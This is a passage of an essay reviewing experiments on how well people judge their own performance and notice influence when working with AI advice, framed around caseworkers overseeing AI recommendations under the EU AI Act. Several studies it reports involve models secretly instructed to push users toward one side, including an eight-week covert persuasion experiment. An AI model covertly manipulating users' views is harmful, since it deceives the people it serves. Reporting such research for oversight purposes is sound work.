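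The finding that survives the dispute is less dramatic than the popular version, but it is still a problem for a regulator. People have only a vague idea of how good they are and tend to overestimate themselves, so those who do badly usually don't report doing badly. An agency therefore cannot find its weak caseworkers by asking them, whether or not their lack of skill is what causes them to misjudge themselves.

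### Solving problems with an AI assistant

Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people solve the same 20 problems with ChatGPT, and required them to prompt it at least once per problem before answering. Participants got 13.0 right on average, compared with 9.5 in the earlier dataset and 13.7 for ChatGPT alone.

Afterwards, participants thought they had got 16.5 right, which Fernandes and colleagues round to about four too many. They had predicted 16.0 before starting, so working through 20 problems had moved their estimate only slightly, and further from their actual score. They also thought ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.7, four more than it did, so some of their misjudgement was about the system rather than themselves. Of the 246 participants, 145 described relying on it heavily, for example by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. If people submit the system's answers, their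 estimate of their own score will depend on how good they think the system is.

The second study gives little support for the idea that AI makes people overconfident. Fernandes and colleagues recruited new participants, offered them a bonus for accurately guessing their own scores, and analysed data from 452 of them.

| | Average score out of 20 | Average guess | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
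| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

In the second study, people without AI overestimated themselves just as much as people with it. In the first study, the bias had been larger with AI than in the earlier dataset, but different researchers had collected the two samples at different times. The second study is the better test because it compared two groups recruited together.

AI did change who overestimated. In the first study, b was 0.45 and σ was 1.01 for people using ChatGPT. With those values, a person who gets 30% right will expect 47%, and a person who gets 80% right will expect 90%, so strong performers now overestimate too. Fernandes and colleagues describe this as the disappearance of the Dunning-Kruger effect, but weak performers were no better at judging themselves. Scores also varied less with AI because nearly everyone had the same assistant, which left smaller differences in performance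 to detect.

Participants who rated their own technical understanding of AI more highly tended to overestimate their scores by more, with correlations of 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second. The link is weak, accounting for about 4% of the differences in overestimation, so it gives only limited cause for concern about a law that promotes AI literacy. Because Fernandes and colleagues measured literacy with a questionnaire, the correlation may reflect a habit of rating oneself highly more than knowledge of AI. It also doesn't show what effect an AI literacy course would have.

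How much people overestimate their performance also depends on the system. ChatGPT got about a third of these problems wrong. Current models would probably solve nearly all of them, so a guess of 16 or 17 could be too low. A person whose estimate is accurate with one version of a tool may not realize that it is wrong for the next version.

### Advice that is nearly always wrong

An operator sometimes has to recognise that they don't know enough to decide. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this in five online experiments with 3,132 people. Because following good advice is sensible, they chose questions on which the advice would be bad. The six questions were about small visual details in films that few online texts are likely to mention, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. StepFun's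 language model Step 3.5 Flash almost always answered them wrongly. Participants could always write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank. The researchers counted hesitant guesses as answers.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could choose to consult the model. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so Marcoccia and colleagues repeated the experiment with recorded wrong answers. In the repeat, people said "I don't know" 44% of the time without AI and 3% with it.

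In the other three experiments, half of the participants had money at stake, gaining 10 cents for each right answer, losing 10 cents for each wrong one and getting nothing for declining. In one of the three, 812 people also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without money at stake, average confidence was 30 among people working alone and 76 among those with access to AI, but the share of right answers was 28% for people working alone and 10% for those with access to AI. People working alone declined only 17% of the time in this experiment, perhaps because being asked to rate their confidence encouraged them to guess.

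The next experiment, with 843 people, dropped the confidence ratings and reminded people of the payment rule at every question. The "wrong" column below is what remains after subtracting right answers and refusals to answer.

| | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
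| AI, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Under this payment rule, answering makes sense only if a person is more likely to be right than wrong. People without AI were right in 46% of the answers they gave (27 of 59), so they were close to breaking even. Those with AI were right in 17% (16 of 92). Over six questions, the average person would lose about 3 cents without AI and 36 cents with it.

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people more willing to decline and that access to AI would weaken this effect, but they found no significant weakening in any of the three experiments. Money raised the rate of "I don't know" by a few points with or without AI, though not always significantly, and the large gap between people with and without AI remained. Money also made people ask for the advice less often, 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in the experiment shown in the table.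 The incentive was small, at 10 cents, and these results don't settle how incentives affect self-monitoring more generally.

In the last experiment, with 853 people, the advice appeared automatically, as a recommendation does on the caseworker's screen. "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1% without money at stake and from 39% to 7% with it. People's trust in the advice evidently did not depend on having to ask for it.

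Marcoccia and colleagues argue that an available answer lowers the threshold at which people decide that they know enough. On a more charitable reading, participants were wrong about the model but may still have judged their own knowledge accurately. They knew that they didn't know the colour of the turtle themselves, and they believed that the chatbot had given them the answer. They got no feedback and had no way of knowing that someone had chosen the questions to defeat the model. A person who believes that chatbots are right about three-quarters of the time can reasonably give the chatbot's answer with 76% confidence.

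That reading doesn't explain everything. The share of right answers fell from 28% to 11%, so some people must have given up an answer they knew or could have reached. People also overrode the same bad advice more often when money was at stake, which suggests that without the money they had some doubt, or could have found some, but didn't act on it. In the terms used for the caseworker, their monitoring may have been working better than their regulation.

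Most systems in use are right far more often than the one in these experiments, and Marcoccia and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows whether "I don't know" becomes as rare when the advice is usually correct. When they put the same questions to newer models (GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash), all of them failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others.

### What explanations do to self-judgement

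Article 14 requires that operators be able to interpret a system's output correctly, and developers often respond by adding an explanation to the output. An explanation could help people see that they have misunderstood something, or it could only make them feel that they understand.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, observed the second outcome in a study of 27 students. The students solved visual puzzles by finding the missing panel of a pattern. They answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and once more after seeing an explanation, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5 each time. The AI's answer raised accuracy from 37% to 50% and left confidence almost unchanged. The explanation then raised confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 without changing accuracy.

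Cohen and colleagues compared kinds of support in two larger studies. Each student answered ten hard questions, selected so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. The researchers recorded how often students recovered from the AI's errors by rejecting its wrong answer and choosing the right one. The study with visual puzzles had 100 students, 20 of whom worked without AI. Recovery ranged from 16% for students who saw a written explanation to 38% for those who saw the probability that the AI gave to each option. The differences between kinds of support were not statistically significant (p = 0.055), but with 20 students in each group, only a large difference would have been significant.

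Low recovery on these puzzles is weak evidence that students failed to doubt the AI. Students working alone solved only 25% of their puzzles, so even those who distrusted the AI's answer would often have failed to find the right one. The recovery measure does not distinguish them from students who suspected nothing. A caseworker who doubts an AI's answer can also ask a colleague or request more documents.

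Written explanations did much better when 80 students answered LSAT questions. Students who saw only the AI's answer corrected 28% of its errors and got 49% of the questions right. Those who also saw explanations from ChatGPT corrected 48% of the errors, still less than half, and got 73% of the questions right, compared with 60% for the AI alone. Cohen and colleagues report the differences in error correction as significant, but they print the same test statistic for error correction and accuracy, so one of the two may have been copied by mistake.

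Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems. But they also asked the model to explain its chosen answer for the visual puzzles and to comment on every option for the LSAT questions. Comments on all four options give a student more to compare with their own reasoning than a case for one option does. The study cannot show whether this accounts for the difference in results, because the models and tasks changed at the same time.

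Koch summarises research that points in a similar direction. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Knowing (not) to know*, Von Zahn and colleagues (2025) found that explanations could improve people's judgement of their own knowledge, and with it their decisions about what to delegate to the AI. According to Koch, this happens when the explanation shows how the model's reasoning differs from the person's. For the caseworker, a note reading "refusal recommended because the applicant resigned" would prompt more useful doubt if the caseworker had already read the file and concluded that the employer had dismissed the applicant, because the caseworker would then have a view to compare with the explanation.

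Confidence in one's own view can help or hurt when people use AI advice, though. In Cohen and colleagues' study of 27 students, those who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 82% of the time when they had rated their confidence at 1, and 36% of the time when they had rated it at 5. Confidence protects people from bad advice only if it is justified. Koch also cites a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted.

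### How much people's confidence reveals

People can overrate themselves on average and still be less sure when they are wrong. In Fernandes and colleagues' first study, average confidence was 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. The average AUC2, which measures how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, was 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. In the second study it was 0.62 with ChatGPT and 0.61 without, so using ChatGPT did not noticeably weaken this ability.

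Some people may lack the ability altogether even if the average person has it. Of the 246 participants in the first study, 36 had an AUC2 no better than chance, and Fernandes and colleagues treat their confidence as uninformative. Twenty problems are too few to establish that. For someone with 13 right answers and 7 wrong ones, the variation in AUC2 from luck alone has a standard deviation of about 0.14. If every participant had a true AUC2 of 0.62, luck would still put nearly a fifth of them below 0.5, which is more than the 15% observed. The results are compatible with a few people having no insight, but also with everyone having the same modest amount.

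People can sometimes judge their own performance fairly well. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 people practise fraction arithmetic, most of them with an AI assistant, and then take a test without it. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in every group, with an AUC2 of 0.75 for people who had practised without AI and 0.70 for those who had practised with the assistant and no other intervention. Participants also slightly underestimated their test scores. However, fractions are a familiar school subject, and people can often tell when they are stuck on them. Someone reviewing an unemployment claim may get fewer such signals.

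Most of these participants were online volunteers or students working on puzzles or trivia for small payments, with no colleagues to consult and no applicant affected by a mistake. None was a professional reviewing cases. Experience and responsibility might make real overseers more careful. But the participants had a clear question with one right answer and no queue of files, which should make it easier to judge their own performance.

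Suppose, all the same, that caseworkers' confidence is about as informative as these participants' was. Of every 100 decisions, 20 are wrong, and the agency rechecks the 20 that caseworkers are least confident about. If confidence ratings for right and wrong decisions follow normal curves with the same spread, the agency will catch about 6 of the 20 errors at an AUC2 of 0.62 and about 9 at 0.75. If it chose the decisions at random, it would catch 4 on average.

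## Experiments on whether people notice that they are being influenced

Noticing influence is harder than judging an answer, because a caseworker never sees what they would have decided without the recommendation. Researchers cannot see this either, so they cannot check a person's belief about whether they were influenced against a known right answer, as they can with confidence.

Random assignment avoids this problem for groups. Suppose 100 caseworkers decide a file without a recommendation and 30 of them refuse the benefit. Another 100 see a recommendation to refuse, and 40 refuse. The recommendation has apparently changed about ten decisions, but the data don't show whose. If everyone in the second group says it did not influence them, about 90 are right, assuming it pushed nobody the other way. An experiment can therefore show that a group was influenced and that most of its members deny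 it, without showing that most of them are wrong.

### Explaining one's own choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. On this view, someone who explains a choice infers a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would. The explanation will be right if the real cause is obvious and plausible, and wrong otherwise.

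In their best-known study, presented as a consumer survey, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs, some of which were meant to make a particular answer more likely in a later task. For example, learning "ocean–moon" was meant to make students more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. The pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers from 10% to 20%. Students almost never mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers, though about a third agreed, when asked, that the pairs had probably had an effect. For each target word, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who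 reported an influence by their estimate of how many had been influenced. The result ranged from 0%, where nobody reported an influence, to 244%, where the number who reported one was more than twice the estimate of how many had been influenced.

People can also report an influence that wasn't there. Some students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% said it had lowered at least one of them. A caseworker who makes this mistake might correct for an influence that never happened and reject good advice.

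People cannot always detect influence by comparing their present opinion with their earlier one, because their memory of the earlier opinion can change too. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Goethals and Reckman on busing, the policy of transporting pupils between districts to integrate schools. High school students gave their opinions and, a week or two later, joined a discussion in which a well-prepared student, secretly working with the researchers, argued against the group's shared view. Most of those who had favoured busing came to oppose it. The researchers then asked the students to recall their original opinions and warned that they would check the answers. On average, the students who had favoured busing remembered having opposed it. A control group remembered its opinions accurately, and no student in the discussions reported a change of mind.

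### When introspection works

Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they accepted that some shoppers may have denied that an item's position affected their choice to avoid looking foolish. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) went further, concluding that Nisbett and Wilson's data don't support their conclusions once one allows for participants responding to what they think the experimenter wants.

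Even the shoppers' answers may have been more accurate than they seem. *Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on everyday confabulation, suggests that position may have made the right-hand stockings look brighter to some people. A shopper who said "I chose the brightest pair" would then have given her real reason, even though the pair was no brighter than the others. Similarly, a caseworker who has just read "refusal recommended" may find the employer's letter more damning than they otherwise would. They could truthfully say that the letter decided the case, although the recommendation had changed how they read it.

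*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related philosophical objection, that sceptics confuse the causes of a mental process with the process itself, which is the proper object of introspection. This may well defend introspection against the stocking study. It helps an overseer less, because automation bias concerns the causes of a judgement. The caseworker needs to know what influenced their reading of the letter as well as what they thought while reading it.

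*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that people can know how they choose. In each of three studies, about 300 people made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. The options differed on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Decision scientists who read a description of the homes task had predicted 0.44.

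People might have worked out their weights from their own choices, without any special access to their own minds. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers' correlations were 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films, so the people who made the choices apparently knew something that their behaviour did not reveal.

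These results concern reasons that people could see and had cause to think relevant, and the researchers had told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose. A recommendation on a caseworker's screen is at least as visible as a kitchen, so the caseworker may recognise its influence better than the shoppers who chose stockings did. Researchers could test this with Morris and colleagues' method by varying the recommendation at random across 100 test files, estimating how much weight each caseworker gives it, and comparing that with the caseworker's own estimate. Accuracy would probably vary widely between caseworkers, as it did in the original studies, where it ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance.

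### Seeing bias in other people

People accept more readily that a bias exists than that they have it. Nisbett and Wilson quote the psychologist Elliot Aronson, who used to explain his theory to participants after an experiment. The participants typically found the theory plausible and thought that many others had reasoned that way, "but not they themselves".

Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) named this tendency in *The Bias Blind Spot*. In three surveys, people rated themselves as less prone to various biases than the average American, their classmates or other travellers at an airport. In a follow-up study, participants who had rated themselves better than average read how the tendency to do so could have affected their ratings, but still insisted that the ratings were accurate and objective. In a final study, people explained their test results in a self-serving way and saw bias in a peer's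 similar explanation but none in their own.

The proposed explanation is that people use different evidence to judge bias in themselves and in others. They check themselves for bias by examining their own thoughts and motives. Because bias is rarely a conscious intention, they find none and conclude that they were objective. They judge other people by their behavior. *Valuing Thoughts, Ignoring Behavior* (Pronin and Kugler, 2007) found that the gap between how people judge their own bias and other people's remained even when observers had access to the other person's thoughts, so lack of access can't be the only cause. People also give their own introspection more weight than anyone else's.

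A caseworker who wonders whether they just went along with the system will remember reading the file but not deciding to defer. A colleague who learns that the caseworker accepted 99 of the last 100 recommendations has better grounds to suspect deference, although the system could also be very accurate.

Research on the mass media has found a similar gap, known as the third-person effect: people think media messages influence others more than themselves. *Understanding the Third-Person Perception*, a meta-analysis of 106 studies by Sun, Pan and Shen (2008), put the average difference at about 0.65 standard deviations, which is fairly large. People could be right about themselves and exaggerate the influence on others, so this difference doesn't show that they underestimate the influence on themselves. Neither effect shows that a particular person is wrong, since some people really are less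 biased than average. But if all of an agency's staff report being less swayed than their colleagues, the agency should not be reassured, because they can't all be right.

### Writing with a biased assistant

Several experiments have measured both whether AI influences people and whether they notice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, whenever they paused, and could accept them word by word. Hidden instructions made the model argue to some participants that social media is good for society, and to others that it is bad.

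People who wrote with the model were about twice as likely to argue for its side as those who wrote unaided. The posts of people who spent four to six minutes writing also moved towards the model's side, so people were not just accepting its text to finish sooner. A later survey found smaller changes in opinion. Of those who had used the favourable model, 45% said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written unaided. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable model and 0.19 with the critical one.

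Jakesch and colleagues then asked participants whether the suggestions had been balanced and reasonable, and whether the assistant had inspired or changed their thinking and argument.

| | Said the suggestions were not balanced and reasonable | Said the assistant had inspired or changed their thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Model agreed with the person | 10% | 34% |
| Model disagreed with the person | 30% | about 20% |

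The second column is weak evidence that people failed to notice the influence. The favourable model raised the share of favourable answers by only ten percentage points, so many of those who denied being influenced may have been right. The first column is stronger evidence, because everyone who used the assistant saw suggestions from a slanted model. Independent raters judged a sample of the full sentences it suggested and found that 86% supported the intended side. However, the question combined two things, so someone who found the suggestions one-sided but reasonable had no clear way to say so.

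People noticed the slant less often when they shared it. *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022) reports the same pattern among people writing film reviews with a biased assistant. Those whose opinion matched its slant did not notice the slant until the researchers told them. One writer saw that the suggestions were negative but assumed that "the system knew [the movie] was bad". Others noticed the bias and still became more negative as they wrote. A caseworker who already suspects applicants of resigning without good reason is therefore the least likely to notice that a system leans towards refusal.

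Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) extended this work in two experiments with more than 2,500 people. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Participants' opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, and most did not recognise its bias or its influence on them.

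### Learning a system's bias

In the writing experiments, the suggestions were on the screen while people formed a view. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested whether a system's bias also affects judgements that people make before they see its answer.

Participants saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more happy or more sad. They then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. The AI had learned from slightly biased human judgements and called 65% of the sets sad, although only half were. Before working with it, participants called 49.9% of the sets sad. The share they called sad before seeing the AI's answer rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials with the AI to 61.4% in the last. People who saw other humans' answers instead showed no such increase.

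People often suggest protecting human judgement by having the person decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. Glickman and Sharot's result suggests that this protects a caseworker from the influence of the recommendation on the current file, but not from the influence of the hundreds they have already seen.

Knowing the answers came from an AI made people more willing to follow them. Participants changed their answer 33% of the time when the AI disagreed with them, but only 17% of the time when the researchers had told them the AI was another person.

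In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right, working with three algorithms in turn. One was always correct, one overstated the percentage by about 25 points on average, and one made random errors. The biased algorithm raised people's average overestimate from 0.6 points to 2.7, and the accurate one cut their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. Glickman and Sharot put these two effects on a common scale and found them equally large. Yet participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, and the influence they reported from the biased algorithm did not differ significantly from that of the random one.

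The comparison depends on what participants understood by "influence". In every trial, they also had to decide how much weight to give the algorithm in a joint answer. Someone who deliberately gave more weight to the accurate algorithm could reasonably say that it had influenced them more. If participants understood the word this way, they knew how much they had chosen to trust the algorithm but didn't notice the bias they had picked up from it. The bias was also small, about two points on a scale of 100, though it reached five points in a follow-up study in which 50 people worked only with the biased algorithm.

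### Using AI more than expected

Self-monitoring also includes noticing how often one uses an AI system. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave people simple tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist, with a chatbot available on the same page. People used it on 47% of the tasks. Another group, who only read the tasks, said they would use AI on 33%. The gap was wider for the easier versions, where the first group used the chatbot on 38% of tasks and the second said they would use AI on 20%.

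This looks like a failure of self-knowledge, but the study cannot show that any individual misjudged their own behaviour, because the two figures come from different people, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. The question also asked how people would prefer to do the task, which is not quite the same as asking them to predict what they would do. Anyone who typed even one prompt counted as having used AI, including those who were curious or only wanted to check an answer. A chatbot is also more tempting when it is just below the answer box than when people only imagine it.

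In another experiment, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do two tasks with or without AI, then let them choose whether to use it on later tasks. Those who had used AI chose it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. They were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster, although on average it was. A few minutes of using AI had affected both how people behaved and whether they thought that behaviour made sense. Yu and colleagues measured this immediately afterwards, so it may have been short-lived inertia.

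### Gradual drift as a hypothesis

Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) propose in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* that effects like these can build up over months. They define drift as a gradual and often unnoticed shift away from a person's starting point, caused by repeated interaction with AI. Cognitive drift affects beliefs, confidence and what people accept as evidence, while behavioural drift affects what they do, including how often they check the system's answers. In their account, drift occurs because AI systems are fluent, responsive and inclined to agree, and people take these qualities as signs that an answer is reliable. People then become more confident without becoming more accurate, and nothing prompts them to reconsider.

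Lopez-Lopez and colleagues present this as a set of conjectures with a research agenda and report no new data. Glickman and Sharot's experiments fit the idea, but they lasted a single session and used faces and dots as stimuli.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment that found much less movement than the hypothesis might suggest. The researchers recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot they had built. For some users, they instructed it to argue against the person's position on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up without arousing suspicion. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, enough to take an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or to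 about the 64th percentile.

People can like an AI's advice without being influenced by it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants preferred an AI adviser to a human one, but on average they made the same donation decisions as people who received no advice.

Neither study rules out drift in a benefit office. Basic income comes up only occasionally in ordinary chats, whereas a caseworker sees a recommendation on every file. The field experiment also measured an opinion, but the greater worry for oversight is that caseworkers gradually stop checking the recommendations.

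A direct test would randomly assign caseworkers to work with or without recommendations and follow them for months. Researchers would record how many documents each caseworker opens and how often they overrule the system, and would periodically ask them whether their habits had changed. They would also need to add cases with known errors, because a caseworker who checks less may have learned that the system is reliable, and Lopez-Lopez and colleagues accept that drift can be beneficial. Drift would be harmful if caseworkers caught fewer of the known errors while remaining just as confident. If their checking stayed steady, or they accurately reported that it had declined, the hypothesis of unnoticed drift would lose support.

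### Knowing about a bias and catching it

The simplest remedy is to warn people, but Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that warning them about the writing assistant's bias, before or after they used it, did not reduce the assistant's influence. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports a similar result with 669 people who edited AI-written paragraphs expressing their own political opinions. Some first had to acknowledge a notice, such as a warning that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme. The notices did not reliably change how often people edited the text or preferred it to their own. Some writers may have understood the warning and chosen to accept the distortion in return for clearer prose.

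Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002) had more success with advertising in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*. They taught students to distrust adverts that rely on a false authority, such as an actor dressed as an expert. In one experiment, they told some students only that people like them were vulnerable to such adverts. Others first rated a misleading advert and then learned that, if they had found it at all convincing, it had fooled them. Only the students who had seen their own mistake became clearly more resistant. The demonstration gave them evidence from their own behaviour, which people with a bias blind spot tend to overlook.

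Noticing an influence may not be enough to resist it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI used personal information to tailor its arguments. Participants acknowledged the influence, but their rankings still changed. Their self-reports were somewhat informative, since people who rated their own expertise lower reported more influence and were in fact more susceptible. In the terms used for the caseworker, participants had some success at monitoring and much less at regulation.

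A general warning about influence can help people with calibration, but detecting a particular influence requires sensitivity. Suppose that recommendations wrongly sway a caseworker in 10 files out of 100. A caseworker who knows this figure is well calibrated about their own bias but may still not know which ten files are affected. If they respond by distrusting every recommendation slightly, they will reject some good advice along with the bad. To do better, they have to be more suspicious of the recommendations in those ten files than in the other 90, and a warning that applies equally to all 100 cannot help them make that distinction. If "remain aware" in the AI Act means noticing the tendency while working, it requires sensitivity as well as calibration.

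There is little evidence on that ability. Jakesch and colleagues asked about influence once, after the task, and Glickman and Sharot asked for an overall rating of each algorithm. Neither tested whether people could pick out the individual judgements that the system had changed. People noticed a slant more often when they disagreed with it, so a caseworker might get a useful signal when a recommendation contradicts what they already think. Writing down a provisional decision before looking at the recommendation could make such signals more frequent, and would also protect the caseworker from misremembering their first view. But if the system has already shaped how they read files, the provisional decision will contain the same bias, and its agreement with the recommendation will look like independent confirmation.

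## How the ability differs between people

Experiments on groups show which mistakes are common, but an agency has to choose individual overseers. If some caseworkers are reliably better than others at sensing their own errors, the agency could give them the oversight work. If self-monitoring is one general ability, the agency could identify these caseworkers with any convenient test, even one that involves judging dots on a screen. If people instead have a separate ability for each kind of task, it would have to test them on casework.

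### One ability or several

In *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020) gave 181 young adults four tasks: remembering word pairs, answering general knowledge questions, judging which of two circles held more dots, and solving a working-memory puzzle with letters and numbers. Each task had 40 two-choice questions, and people rated their confidence after every answer.

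People who were confident on one task tended to be confident on the others, with correlations between 0.19 and 0.39. The correlations for metacognitive efficiency depended heavily on the method of analysis.

| Pair of tasks | Each person scored separately | Hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|
| Word pairs and dots | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Word pairs and general knowledge | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Word pairs and puzzle | 0.18 | 0.44 |
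| Dots and general knowledge | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Dots and puzzle | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| General knowledge and puzzle | 0.12 | 0.41 |

Separate scoring treats each person's score as exact, although 40 decisions give only a rough estimate. The hierarchical model estimates everyone's efficiency and the correlations together, and allows for the uncertainty in each score. When Mazancieux and colleagues simulated data with known correlations, the hierarchical model estimated those correlations more accurately than separate scoring with 40 decisions per task, but not with 400.

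Noisy scores hide a correlation in a predictable way:

Observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

The hierarchical correlations average 0.48 and the separately scored ones average 0.15, but noise could explain most of the difference. Rahnev's split-half reliability for 50 decisions was 0.42, and these tests were slightly shorter. If both tests had a reliability of 0.42, a true correlation of 0.48 would be measured as 0.20.

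It could also explain why most earlier studies found no significant correlation between domains, as Rahnev suggests. The studies that Mazancieux and colleagues cite had only 23 to 52 participants. If noise reduces a true correlation of 0.4 to 0.2, a study of 52 people will miss it about 70% of the time, and a study of 23 people about 85% of the time. The format of the tasks also matters, according to *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types*. Several early studies compared a visual task in which people chose between two options with a memory task in which they answered yes or no, and people may not judge their "yes" and "no" answers equally well.

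Noise can explain any missing correlation, though, so the case for a general ability needs positive evidence. The hierarchical estimates are imprecise. The correlation of 0.41 for word pairs and general knowledge, for example, has a 95% range from 0.14 to 0.66. Mazancieux and colleagues also chose this analysis after collecting the data, replacing the one they had preregistered.

Lund, Correa and colleagues (2025), in *Domain generality in metacognitive ability*, preregistered a study that tested people on visual perception, memory and two areas of general knowledge, nutrition and global economics. Efficiency correlated across domains even when they controlled for cognitive ability, so the general part is not just intelligence. The domains shared up to 15–20% of the variation, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.39 to 0.45. The lowest correlation was between the two areas of knowledge,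 although the questions looked alike and people did equally well on both. This is a problem for a benefit agency, whose work depends mostly on knowledge. A caseworker who can tell when they are unsure about the rules on resignation may not be able to do so for the rules on housing costs.

Other large studies find less in common between tasks. *Metacognition in Decision-Making Across Domains and Modalities* analysed ten tasks and between 253 and 547 adults in Denmark and Poland. It found a weak general ability, with one cluster for perceptual tasks and another for cognitive ones. In *Psychiatrically relevant signatures of domain-general decision-making and metacognition in the general population*, 473 people did two tasks. Their confidence levels correlated at 0.52 between the tasks, but their metacognitive efficiency correlated at only 0.09, though noisier efficiency scores may explain part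 of that gap.

Suppose an agency tests its caseworkers with a dot task and excludes the lowest-scoring tenth, who average about 1.75 standard deviations below the mean. If dot scores correlate with self-monitoring in casework at 0.09, the excluded people will average about the 44th percentile on self-monitoring in casework, so the exclusions will be almost random. Even with a correlation of 0.45, they would average about the 21st percentile, and many would be good at monitoring their own casework.

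A correlation between tasks done in one sitting also does not necessarily reflect a lasting trait. Rahnev's test-retest figures are low, so self-monitoring may change from day to day.

### Age, symptoms and beliefs

The evidence on age is thin. Palmer, David and Fleming (2014), in *Effects of age on metacognitive efficiency*, tested adults between 18 and 84 and found that efficiency fell with age on a visual task but not clearly on a memory task. Because the study compared people of different ages at one time, it cannot separate ageing from differences between generations. The tasks also did not involve knowledge that people build up over a career, where an older caseworker might have an advantage.

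Researchers have studied psychiatric symptoms more thoroughly. Hohendorf and Bauer (2023), in *Metacognitive sensitivity and symptoms of mental disorder*, combined 20 studies that compared people with and without symptoms. They included only studies in which both groups did about equally well on the task. In the 12 studies of psychosis-related symptoms, sensitivity was 0.53 standard deviations lower in people with symptoms (95% range 0.35 to 0.71). In the eight studies of other conditions, mostly compulsivity and addiction, it was 0.24 standard deviations lower, but the range included zero. No study of anxiety or depression met their criteria.

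*Metacognitive biases in anxiety-depression and compulsivity extend across perception and memory* reports that people with more symptoms of anxiety and depression are less confident on both perception and memory tasks, while those with more compulsive symptoms are, on some measures, more confident. Low confidence doesn't imply poor insight, since an anxious caseworker who doubts all their decisions may still doubt the incorrect ones most. Hohendorf and Bauer describe a study of the general population by Rouault, Seow and colleagues in which people with more symptoms of anxiety and depression had higher metacognitive efficiency, and people with more compulsive symptoms had lower efficiency.

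A diagnosis would be a poor basis for choosing operators. The largest difference, 0.53 standard deviations, was between people with psychosis-related symptoms and people without symptoms. If scores in both groups follow normal curves with the same spread, a pass mark that excludes the lowest 10% of people without symptoms would exclude about 23% of those with psychosis-related symptoms, so more than three-quarters of them would pass.

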